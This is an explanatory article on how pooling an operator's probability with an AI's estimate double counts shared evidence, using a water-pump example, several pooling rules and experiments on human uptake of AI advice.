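# Double counting when human probabilities are shaped by the AI they are pooled with

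## What does it mean to count the same evidence twice?

Double counting is an error in combining probability estimates. It happens when two people, or a person and a machine, base their estimates of how likely a claim is partly on the same evidence, and whoever combines the estimates treats each as a separate confirmation. The combined estimate is then more extreme than the evidence warrants. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1968) studied how to pool the probability judgments of people whose experience partly overlaps, when nobody can identify the observations they share. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) recounts how engineers who merge readings from several sensors have long struggled with the same problem. AI systems make double counting common because operators often read a system's estimate before giving their own, and because the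 system learned much of its information from text that people wrote.

Suppose the operator of a water plant puts the chance that a certain pump will fail this month at 80%, and the plant's AI system also gives 80%. Whether their agreement should raise the estimate above 80% depends on how the operator arrived at her figure. If she listened to the bearings and made up her mind before seeing any of the system's output, the combined estimate should be well above 80%. If she copied the number from the system's screen, her figure adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 80%. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2008) makes the same point with a group whose members all give a hypothesis 70%. If they have identical information, the group has good reason to stay at 70%, but if their information differs, the right figure may be much higher or much lower.

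### Odds, evidence and agreement

A credence is the probability that a person or system gives to a claim, here 0.8. Odds express a credence p as the ratio p/(1−p), so 0.8 becomes 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the AI raises an alarm for 80% of the pumps that are about to fail and 20% of sound ones, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Bayes' rule revises a credence on new evidence by multiplying the earlier odds (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio. With even prior odds, the alarm gives 1 × 4 = 4 to 1, which is the 80% on the screen.

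Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), are often easier to work with because they turn multiplication into addition. Multiplying 1 by 4, for example, becomes ln 1 + ln 4 = 0 + 1.386. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up, whatever the starting probability.

An opinion pool is a rule that combines several credences into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the example of three climate experts with credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whose plain average is 0.5. Other pools multiply credences instead of averaging them, and the rules differ in how they treat evidence that several people share.

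Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid when the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one source's report doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose the operator is as accurate as the AI and also sounds the alarm for 80% of failing pumps and 20% of sound ones. If the two judge independently, both raise the alarm for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of failing pumps and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of sound ones. The double alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and supports a credence of 16/17, or 0.941, because two observers who look at different things will seldom both mistake a sound pump for a failing one. If the operator instead copies the screen, both alarms go off for 80% of failing pumps and 20% of sound ones, so the ratio is 4 again and the credence stays at 0.8. Her agreement with the AI was certain whatever state the pump was in, so it adds no information about the pump.

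The condition "once the truth is fixed" excludes a harmless association between the two alarms. If half of all pumps are about to fail, the independent operator and the AI each raise the alarm 50% of the time. They raise it together 34% of the time, whereas unrelated alarms would coincide only 25% of the time. Dietrich explains this association with two jurors who each notice something suspicious about a defendant. Learning what one juror saw raises the probability of guilt, and so also the probability that the other saw something suspicious. Double counting concerns the association that remains among guilty defendants alone, or among innocent defendants alone.

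Two people who are each at 80% can together justify 94%, a figure neither holds. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this effect synergy and criticize other updating rules for failing to produce it. The direction of the effect depends on the prior. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, considers two people with separate evidence who are both at 0.75. If their prior was even, the right joint figure is 0.9. If it was 0.75, the joint figure stays at 0.75, because neither has learned anything that bears on the claim. If it was 0.9, the joint figure drops to 0.5, because each has found evidence against the claim. We can therefore conclude little from two matching probabilities without knowing where both people started and what each has seen since.

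### An operator and an AI with unequal evidence

In this example the prior odds are still even. The noise of the bearings, which only the operator has heard, favours failure by 2 to 1, so on her own she would give a credence of 0.667. The sensor record, which only the AI has processed, favours failure by 4 to 1, so on its own the AI would give 0.8. The correct combined odds are 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 to 1, a credence of 8/9 or 0.889. In log-odds the sum is 0.693 + 1.386 = 2.079.

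Now suppose the operator reads the AI's estimate before she reports her own. If she reasons perfectly, she multiplies the two ratios herself and reports 8 to 1, which is the correct figure for the combined evidence. But the plant's software might then treat her 8 to 1 as independent of the AI's estimate and multiply it by the AI's 4 to 1. The result would be 32 to 1, or 0.970, which counts the sensor record twice. Teaching the operator to reason better would not help, because the mistake is in how the software combines her figure with the AI's.

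A person may take up only part of the AI's evidence. Her uptake, β, is the share of that evidence, in log-odds, that she has already added to her own credence. The perfect reasoner above has β = 1. An operator with β = 0.5 adds half of 1.386 to her own 0.693, which brings her to 1.386, or 4 to 1. She then reports 80%, exactly as the AI does. Two matching reports of 80% can therefore arise in different ways, and the correct pooled credence depends on how they arose.

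| How the operator came to 80% | Her own evidence | Uptake (β) | Correct combined odds | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged without seeing the AI's estimate | 4 to 1 | 0 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |
| Had some evidence and added half of the AI's | 2 to 1 | 0.5 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| Adopted the AI's estimate | none | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 |

### How evidence comes to be shared

In all of these histories, evidence passes from one party to the other only when the operator reads the AI's output on the case in front of her. Longer chains work the same way. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and models can quote and summarise a single observation, and feed it back to a model, until it looks like several reports in agreement. In the paper's formal treatment, each report is linked to the reports it came from, and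 the evidence behind a conversation is the set of distinct observations at the ends of those links. A report that only relays an earlier one adds nothing to that set, so it should not change the log-odds.

Evidence can also overlap because of what the human and the AI took in beforehand. A language model may have learned from the same manuals and textbooks that formed its users' opinions, and a developer may put people's forecasts into its prompt. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as a collection of separate cues and defines an overlap coefficient, λ, as the share of the AI's cues that the human already holds. At λ = 0.5, half of the AI's evidence is new to the human. In the paper's example, both rely on the standard textbook derivation to answer a physics question, so the overlap can be large even if neither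 has seen the other's answer.

The pump example gives 8 to 1 only because the operator's evidence is private. Suppose instead that her 2 to 1 came from a passage in a maintenance manual, not from the bearings, and that the same passage supplied half of the AI's 4 to 1 in log-odds. The AI's figure then already includes all her evidence, so the correct combination is 4 to 1. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a physician counts key test results again without realizing that the AI's recommendation already includes them. The hypothetical AI also draws on medical textbooks and physicians' past decisions, so its recommendation partly reflects the judgment of the physician's own profession.

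Software can record much of the reading. It can log when it displayed an estimate, to whom, and whether that person entered her own figure before or after, along with the test results and forecasts in a prompt. Such a log establishes exposure but not uptake. It may show that the operator opened the screen at nine o'clock, but not how much of the estimate she took in. Records of learning are much poorer. Nobody keeps a list of what an engineer has read in twenty years, and even a full archive of a model's training text would not by itself show which passages produced the estimate for this pump.

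Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, describes several further limits to what records can establish. He uses the term "evidence root" for a source from which several reports descend. Three analysts who predict that a firm will default may each have studied something different (its accounts, its bank payments, its suppliers), or they may have based three different arguments on one credit-rating report. Even an accurate record of roots can mislead. Two datasets with separate roots may sample the same population. A model instructed only to paraphrase a report may correct or add to it from what it learned in training, so the lack of a new document does not prove the lack of new evidence. People who profit from seeming independent can also leave out their sources. The reports themselves cannot, in general, show whether they are independent, because their wording may be the same either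 way. Starting from an even prior, two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time support a probability of 0.845 if they are independent and 0.700 if one is a copy.

### Shared evidence and shared error

Two sources can share a true fact or a mistake. Suppose the operator and the AI both know that the maintenance crew skipped the pump's last service. This shared evidence is a reason to expect failure, and it should count once. Suppose instead that both rely on a pressure gauge that reads high. They will then agree as readily when a pump is sound as when it is failing. Counting the gauge once corrects only part of the error, because the reading deserved less weight than either gave it. A log could show that both used the gauge, but not that the gauge was wrong.

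Mistakes can also coincide because two readers go wrong in the same way. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the errors of two sources move together once the truth is fixed. Bara separates its causes in a simple model where several readers estimate a quantity from one document. The document is off by a random error of variance σ², and each reader adds a reading error of variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m reports has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m, so adding readers reduces the reading error but not the document's error. If the readers are copies of one language model, their reading errors may coincide as well, and then part of ν² remains however many copies read the document. Bara had a language model work out the revenue of fictional companies from short memos, and found a correlation of about 0.72 between its errors on repeated readings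 of the same memo. The memos were synthetic and the model was small, so the result shows that the effect can be large but doesn't establish its size elsewhere.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) argues that differences in what human forecasters know often matter more than measurement noise. An operator and an AI may well share both facts and errors, for example because both learned from the same textbook.

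The more reports share errors, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides. Shao and colleagues built artificial cases in which a source issues three reports on a yes-or-no question, each with a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports carry the full weight of three if they err independently. They carry the weight of 1.70 independent reports when the correlation between their correctness is 0.3, of 1.27 when it is 0.6, and of a single report only when it is 1. Keeping only one report from each source would avoid double counting, but it would also discard evidence whenever the correlation is below 1.

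### Acting on a pooled credence

An AI that maximises expected value chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted payoff, and if it pools credences, it uses the pooled figure as the probability. Suppose that replacing a failing pump in time gains one unit and replacing a sound one loses 19, so that replacement is worthwhile only above a credence of 0.95. At the correct credence of 0.889, the AI would leave the pump alone. At the double-counted 0.970, it computes an expected gain of 0.39 units and replaces the pump, although the evidence implies an expected loss of 1.22. Nothing later in the calculation corrects the error, because uncertainty about the pump enters only through the credence. Human review makes matters worse here, because the operator formed her opinion partly by reading the AI's estimate, and her opinion pushes the pooled figure over the threshold. Ignoring agreement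 altogether would also be a mistake. Amin and colleagues describe a disease so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's can justify treatment on its own, and in such a case two independent bodies of evidence may together be enough.

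## Which pooling rules double count, and in what way?

A pooling rule combines credences without any record of how the sources arrived at them. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) lists this as one advantage of pooling, since software can then combine the outputs of very different sources. The paper also notes that the ideal combined figure generally depends on other information too, such as the priors behind the credences and any statistical dependence between the sources. Anyone who chooses a pooling rule therefore makes an assumption about shared evidence, often without noticing.

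To apply these assumptions to the water plant, let h = ln 2 be the operator's private evidence and a = ln 4 the AI's. The AI reports a, and the operator reports h + βa, where β is her uptake of the AI's report. Experiments have to determine how large β is in practice. The correct combination is h + a, or odds of 8 to 1, whatever the value of β.

Several rules multiply the log-odds of each report by a weight and add the results. With a weight w_H for the operator and w_A for the AI, this gives

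pooled log-odds = w_H·(h + βa) + w_A·a = w_H·h + (w_A + β·w_H)·a

The AI's evidence enters twice, once directly with weight w_A and once through the operator with weight β·w_H.

The multiplicative pool sets both weights to 1. The logarithmic pool uses weights that sum to 1, here one half each, so it averages the two log-odds. An extremised pool multiplies that average by a factor γ greater than 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. At γ = 2, it is the same as the multiplicative pool. The linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, w_H·p_H + w_A·p_A, so the formula above describes it only roughly.

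The table gives the pooled credence that the pump will fail, with equal weights throughout. The correct figure is 0.889 in every column.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's report | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 |
| AI's report | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Linear pool | 0.733 | 0.800 | 0.844 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| Extremised pool, γ = 1.5 | 0.826 | 0.889 | 0.931 |
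| Multiplicative pool | 0.889 | 0.941 | 0.970 |

### Multiplying the odds

With both weights at 1, the pooled log-odds are h + (1 + β)a. The operator's evidence counts once and the AI's counts 1 + β times, so the pooled odds are 8 to 1 at β = 0, 16 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 32 to 1 at β = 1. The error is βa, which always pushes the result in the direction of the AI's evidence. If β were known, software could subtract βa from the operator's reported log-odds before pooling.

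Multiplying people's odds is well justified when their evidence is private. Dietrich and List derive this rule from a condition they call individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the pooled credence to be the same whether one person learns a fact before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. If two people both learn a fact with likelihood ratio L before the pooling, each person's odds include L, so the product includes L². Taking the square root of the product, which gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool, reduces L² to L. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) describes the square root as the discount for such shared evidence, but it also shrinks evidence that only one person had, which should count in full.

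*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) lists three assumptions under which multiplying is exact. The reports must be calibrated (claims given 80% come true 80% of the time), they must start from the same prior, and their evidence must be conditionally independent. An operator with β = 1 meets only the first two. Her 8 to 1 is the right conclusion from everything she knows, and a long record of such reports would show excellent calibration, as could the AI's record. A plant that audits each source separately would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the pooled figure is far too high.

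The same problem arises when the AI is the decision maker. *Combining Expert Judgments*, an early derivation of multiplicative pooling, proves that, for a single expert and a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply their own probability by the expert's and rescale the result. This works if the expert formed a view separately. If the AI treats its operator as the expert after she has read its estimate, it counts its own evidence twice, because it multiplies that evidence by a report that already contains it.

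### Double counting the base rate

A base rate that both parties know is also shared evidence, even if neither has read the other's output. Suppose 10% of pumps of this type fail in a given month, and neither the operator nor the AI knows anything else about this one. Each gives odds of failure of 1 to 9. Multiplying the two odds gives 1 to 81, or a probability of 1.2%, although neither has evidence that this pump is safer than average.

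The remedy is to divide out the extra copy of the prior. For a base rate π and two reports with odds o_H and o_A, the formula is

combined odds = o_H × o_A × (1 − π)/π

With π = 0.1, the last term is 9, which brings odds of 1 to 81 back to 1 to 9. For n people who share a prior, Dietrich and List divide by that prior n − 1 times. In the running example the prior odds are 1, so dividing by them changes nothing.

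A low base rate can even reverse the effect of new evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive in people who have it as in people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. If two doctors each run a separate test of this strength, with independent errors, and both tests come back positive, the correct probability is about 9%. Multiplying the doctors' posterior odds instead gives about 0.01%, a tenth of the probability before any testing, because the product counts the low base rate twice and this outweighs the second positive result.

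As Tammet and colleagues point out, dividing out the prior removes only the duplicated prior. If one test tends to give a false positive when the other does, the correction doesn't remove that dependence, and in the pump example the sensor record is still counted twice. The correction also requires knowing the prior. An AI may output 80% without giving its base rate, and the operator may have started from a different one. Dietrich and List show how to divide out a separate prior for each person and then put in a common one, but acknowledge that this requires a great deal of information.

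### Averaging the log-odds

The weights of a logarithmic pool sum to one, so if both parties learn a fact that adds L to each of their log-odds, the pool's log-odds rise by w_H·L + w_A·L = L, and the fact counts exactly once. Dietrich and List call this property external Bayesianity, which means that updating everyone on a common fact and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and updating afterwards. The property suits a group whose members have all seen the same evidence, but not an operator who has read the AI's estimate and also has information of her own.

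In the uptake formula, the weight on the AI's evidence is w_A + β·w_H, which can't exceed 1 as long as β is at most 1. The logarithmic pool therefore never counts that evidence more than once, but it gives the operator's evidence too little weight. At equal weights and full uptake, the pooled log-odds are 0.5h + a, so the AI's evidence has twice the weight of the operator's, although the designers meant the two to be equal.

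Lowering the AI's stated weight does not solve this. At full uptake, the AI's evidence still gets a total weight of w_A + w_H = 1, because any weight the designers take from the AI goes to an operator who repeats its evidence. Suppose the designers rightly distrust the sensors, whose record is worthless, and give the AI a weight of only 0.3. The correct credence is then 0.667, from the bearings alone. The pool gives 0.711 if the operator has not seen the AI's estimate, but 0.867 if she has fully absorbed it.

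When the AI's evidence is sound, though, exposure brings the average closer to the correct odds of 8 to 1 in the running example. The equal-weight pool gives 2.83 to 1 at β = 0, 4 to 1 at β = 0.5 and 5.66 to 1 at β = 1. Averaging discards half of each side's evidence, and the operator's reading restores the AI's half. At β = 1 an error of −0.5h remains, because half of her own evidence is still missing. Weights of 1 for the operator and 0 for the AI would remove that error too, because her probability at β = 1 already combines all the evidence correctly.

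The improvement depends on the two parties' evidence pointing the same way. Suppose the bearings had sounded healthy, which is evidence of 2 to 1 against failure. The correct odds would then be 2 to 1 in favour of failure, a credence of 0.667. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 0.586 if the operator has seen nothing from the AI, and 0.667 at β = 0.5, which happens to be correct. At full uptake it gives 0.739, which is too high because the pool gives her contrary evidence only half its proper weight. Averaging can therefore produce overconfidence too, though less than multiplying, which here gives 8 to 1, or 0.889.

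### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool gives 0.733, 0.800 and 0.844 as uptake rises, close to the logarithmic pool and for much the same reason. Both pools stay between the two reports, so neither can reach 0.889 until one of the reports does. Satopää illustrates this limit in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* with two doctors who each give a 90% probability that a patient is healthy, one from an MRI scan and the other from a blood test. Together the two results justify a probability above 90%, but every kind of average gives exactly 90%.

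Satopää attributes this failure to the arithmetic mean giving private information too little weight. In his analysis the mean gives shared information the right weight, so he disputes some researchers' explanation that it double counts that information. Raising the weights would represent private information better but overstate shared information, and the best linear rule accepts some overstatement. If double counting were the problem, the obvious way to repair the average of an operator and an AI would be to pull it back towards 50%. In the running example, this would make the average worse because it is already too low.

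The linear pool handles new shared evidence less well than the logarithmic pool. Suppose one person is at 10% and another at 90%, and both then learn a fact with a likelihood ratio of 9. Their credences rise to 50% and 98.8%, which average to 74%. Averaging first gives 50%, which the same fact then raises to 90%. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 90% in either order.

Averaging probabilities is correct when each one describes a separate possibility and only one of those possibilities applies. Tammet and colleagues consider a question about "Cambridge" that could refer to the English or the American city. If the claim has a 30% probability for one city and 80% for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%. The operator and the AI, in contrast, have evidence about the same pump, and each has noticed something that bears on the other's conclusion.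 Dietrich and List accept averaging, or the linear pool, on procedural grounds because it gives each person's opinion a share in the collective one, but they find no justification for it as a way to use evidence.

### Extremising an average

Extremising is meant to restore the confidence that averaging removes. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* uses a coin example to show that the right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. The two-headed coin always lands heads and the fair one does so half the time, so a forecaster who sees the flip should put the probability of the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters watched this flip, the pooled probability should stay at 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin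 and each saw heads, it should be 4/5. On the log-odds scale, γ should be 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the forecasters report the same numbers in both.

The paper also gives a reason to extremise by default. In its model, if the forecasters use different amounts of information, an average closely related to the logarithmic pool is more likely than not to need a push outwards. This helps explain why extremising has improved many forecasts by people. But the result does not fix the size of the push, and reading the AI's output changes the right size. In the running example, the factor that produces the correct 8 to 1 is

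γ = 2(h + a) / (h + (1 + β)a)

which is 2 at β = 0, 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 1.2 at β = 1. A company might fit a factor of 2 to old records, from a time when operators worked without the AI, and keep it after putting the AI's estimate on their screens. It would then be using the multiplicative pool on shared evidence, and would get 0.970 from a perfectly reasonable operator.

Refitting the factor would help, but no single factor is right in every case, because the right one depends on the evidence even when the operator's uptake stays the same. At β = 0.5, γ = 1.5 is exactly right when the bearings favour failure by 2 to 1. If the bearings count against failure by 2 to 1, the right factor is 1, and using 1.5 gives 0.739 instead of the correct 0.667.

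Tammet and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations where each source had one observation of its own and one that both had seen. The best common weight on the two log-odds was 0.6, and some loss remained at every weight they tried. At 0.6, the shared observation counts 1.2 times and each private one 0.6 times, which is the compromise Satopää describes for linear rules. Extremising also moves a shared base rate further from 50%. With γ = 1.5, two reports of 10% that reflect only the base rate become 3.6%.

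A fitted factor also doesn't show how much evidence the sources share. Tammet and colleagues show that γ = 1 is exact when both sources have the same evidence, and also when they have separate evidence but each doubles the log-odds that its evidence justifies. A plain logarithmic average might therefore do well on past cases either because the sources' evidence overlaps or because they are overconfident. If training later removed the overconfidence, the same average would become underconfident.

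### What the errors cost

Tammet and colleagues measure the error from a wrong rule with a betting game. A bettor divides her money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled credence, at even odds. Her wealth grows fastest in the long run if that credence is correct, so they measure the error by how far her growth falls short of that rate, in bits per round (one bit is a factor of two in wealth). With two independent sources, a simple average of probabilities gave a shortfall of 0.089 bits per round. After ten rounds, this leaves the bettor with about 54% of what she would have had using the correct credences. With a base rate of 30%, counting it twice gave a shortfall of 0.056 bits per round.

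For the pump, the same measure gives a shortfall of 0.100 bits for the logarithmic pool at β = 0 and 0.097 bits for the multiplicative pool at β = 1. Averaging separate evidence therefore loses about as much here as multiplying shared evidence. After full uptake (β = 1), the logarithmic pool loses only 0.009 bits, so multiplying loses about ten times as much as averaging.

A developer who compares the rules by how often they land on the right side of 50% will not see differences in how they double count, because the scores will be identical. Tammet and colleagues prove that the equal-weight linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools all exceed 50% in the same cases, when the two credences add up to more than 1. Extremising never moves a credence across 50%, so it does not change the score either.

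The rules can lead to different decisions when the threshold for acting is higher. If replacing a sound pump loses 19 units, the threshold is 0.95, and the multiplicative pool exceeds it once the operator's uptake is above about 0.62. The averages stay below it at any uptake between 0 and 1, because neither party ever reports more than 0.889. This is part of the case for the logarithmic pool as a cautious choice.

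With different stakes, the linear and logarithmic pools can be too cautious. If replacing a sound pump loses only 6 units, the threshold for replacement falls to 6/7, or 0.857. At the correct probability of 0.889, replacement has an expected gain of 0.22 units. The multiplicative pool recommends replacement at every level of uptake, though its probability is correct only at β = 0 and too high at larger β. The linear and logarithmic pools reach only 0.844 and 0.850 even after full uptake, so an AI that relied on either would leave the pump running and miss this gain.

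## What do people do with an AI estimate they have read?

In the pump example, the operator's uptake β is an assumption. Experiments are needed to measure how much of an AI's estimate people take up, which varies with the person and the case. Most people move only part of the way from their first opinion towards the AI's estimate. Many also overlook the evidence that they and the AI both had from the start, which adds to the errors from the pooling rules.

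### How far people move

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, measured this movement in an online forecasting game that 69 people played as part of a university course. In every round, each player, acting as a city manager, read a task card, forecast a number (such as the applications to a municipal grant programme), saw some advice and gave a final forecast. A label attributed the advice to "enterprise AI" (the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the advice in advance, so the results show how people treat advice with these labels, not how good any AI is.

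The researchers then looked for the weighted average of first forecast and advice that came closest to the players' final forecasts.

| Advice on the screen | Weight on own first forecast | Weight on enterprise AI | Weight on personal AI | Weight on human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | – | 0.55 | – |
| Human expert | 0.45 | – | – | 0.55 |
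| Both AIs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | – |

The ranking of the sources is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two AIs shown on their own overlap (0.42 to 0.79 and 0.36 to 0.70), and because every player saw the sources in the same order and with the same tasks. The weights also depend on the method of averaging. When Liu and Sinchaisri computed the share of the distance to the advice that each player moved, then averaged over players, they got 0.38 for enterprise AI and 0.41 for personal AI. The fitted weights are higher partly because rounds in which the first forecast was far from the advice influence them more.

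These weights are not values of β, because a weight of 0.55 means a person covers 55% of the distance between two numbers, whereas β applies to log-odds. If the operator moves 55% of the way from her own 0.667 to the AI's 0.8, she reports 0.740, or odds of 2.85 to 1, which corresponds to β = 0.25. If the bearings had sounded healthy and put her at 0.333, the same weight would bring her to 0.590, or β = 0.76.

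Another experiment suggests that neither kind of number is constant across cases. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people in the United States photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave one of two recommendations, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Over some 60,000 pairs of answers, the average move was 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. Participants moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident first answer. When it agreed with them, they often kept their first answer. After an "Over 21" recommendation, the average revision was indistinguishable from zero for those who had started above about 0.62. However, fewer than half of the participants individually passed the test for such a cut-off.

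If operators behave this way, most of the double counting will occur when they first disagreed with the AI. An operator who already expected the pump to fail would change her estimate little when the AI agreed, so multiplying her odds by the AI's would do little harm. An operator who expected the pump to hold would incorporate much of the AI's evidence into her estimate, and the software would then count that evidence again. But the face experiment gave people only a direction, not a probability. An operator who reads "80%" also learns how strong the AI's evidence is, and may react differently.

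People also differ widely from the average. In part of the city game, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. Of the 69 players, 20 never saw it in ten such rounds and three saw it every time. Using one average β in a pool would be wrong for both groups. With the longest code and the shortest time limit, only 27 of 58 attempts revealed the advice, so a log of attempts would overstate how often players saw it.

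Uptake may also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, though individuals still differed greatly. Agreement is weaker evidence of uptake than a measured revision, because a radiologist may have seen the clot without the AI's help. Still, a hospital that estimated β in the first year and never updated it could be using a figure that is much too low.

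An older experiment with chatbots shows why gains in accuracy don't measure how far people adopted the AI's estimates. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a large language model (LLM). One group's assistant gave advice in the style of expert forecasters. Another group's was deliberately designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that made no numerical predictions. Both assistants improved accuracy over the control group, by 24% to 28%. Without one question that produced extreme results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%. People therefore benefited from an assistant whose probabilities they had reason to distrust, perhaps because it also supplied facts and arguments. If some of them adopted its overconfidence,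 pooling their forecasts with the assistant's own probability would count that overconfidence twice.

### Taking the AI for an independent witness

A person may give an AI's estimate a low weight for a bad reason, but she has a good reason if the estimate rests partly on evidence she has already used. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Amin and colleagues trace the idea to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), in which Enke and Zimmermann showed experimentally that people systematically neglect correlation when they combine information from several sources.

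The earlier example with the maintenance manual shows the mistake in its simplest form. The AI's odds of 4 to 1 already take into account the passage behind the operator's 2 to 1, so the correct combined odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. An operator who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence multiplies the two odds and gets 8 to 1, or 0.889. She makes this error herself, before any software pools the estimates.

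People can do better if someone makes the overlap plain. In *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (2024), Strueder and Windschitl asked participants how likely a pair of tennis players was to win a doubles match. In the first study, with 241 participants, two scouts gave identical forecasts. In some trials each scout had watched a different player, and in others both had watched both players. The players were paired at random, so one player's skill carried no information about the other's. After hearing the second scout, participants correctly moved closer to certainty when the scouts had separate evidence than when they had the same evidence. A second study, in which the two scouts' forecasts differed slightly, gave the same result.

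Earlier experiments reviewed by Strueder and Windschitl found that people were largely insensitive to how much their advisers' evidence overlapped. One explanation is that people can easily see that two forecasts agree but have to infer that they share a source. An operator who reads "80%" on a screen has to make that inference, because nothing on the screen refers to the manual.

Failing to account for shared evidence doesn't always make people overconfident. People given two numerical forecasts mostly average them, which is too cautious if the advisers used different evidence. Whether a person who ignores the overlap overcounts it depends on whether she averages probabilities or adds up evidence. We can't tell from the tennis studies how professionals treat an AI in their own field.

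### Radiologists and an AI that read the same X-ray

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied this question with 227 professional radiologists. The study first appeared in 2023, and the figures here come from the August 2026 revision. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They diagnosed past patients of Stanford's hospitals from chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of a set of abnormalities.

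In the experiment, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. The AI had access only to the X-ray, so the history was evidence available only to the human, like the noise of the bearings.

For each abnormality, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present. Labels such as "unlikely" and "possible" divided the slider into six ranges. The radiologists also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. To see how the AI changed radiologists' opinions, the researchers had some of them assess the same patients with and without it. The Vietnamese group assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier output. Another 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients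 first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once, which allowed the researchers to check for effects of repetition.

No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists and counted an abnormality as present if the average exceeded 0.5. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. If the AI, the participants and the panel all misread the same shadow, the AI and the participants would be scored as correct. The results held under several other definitions of the standard, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

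By this measure the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its predictions with theirs would have been more accurate still. Showing radiologists the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure without the AI, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Clinical history, in contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

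To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a rule on the log-odds scale:

log-odds with the AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

A Bayesian has b = d = 1, provided that the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI's prediction adds to her own information. The researchers compared this correct version with one in which radiologists use the ratio that the prediction would have for someone who had not seen the X-ray. The second version fitted the data much better, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. On average, the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it about a quarter of its full weight in log odds. At that weight, a likelihood ratio of 4 from an AI would count as only about 1.4.

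The two sources were far from independent. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the radiologists' probabilities rose with the AI's prediction even when they had not seen it, because both were based on the same image. A radiologist who ignores this can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, the AI gives a probability of 30%, and the radiologist has already put it at 40%. Compared with the base rate, the AI's 30% looks like evidence for the abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of almost 4, so she raises her estimate. But her 40% already reflects what makes this image more suspicious than average, and the AI's lower probability may be a reason to lower hers. In the experiment, radiologists reported higher probabilities on average after seeing AI predictions between 20% and 60%, where the correct rule implies lower ones.

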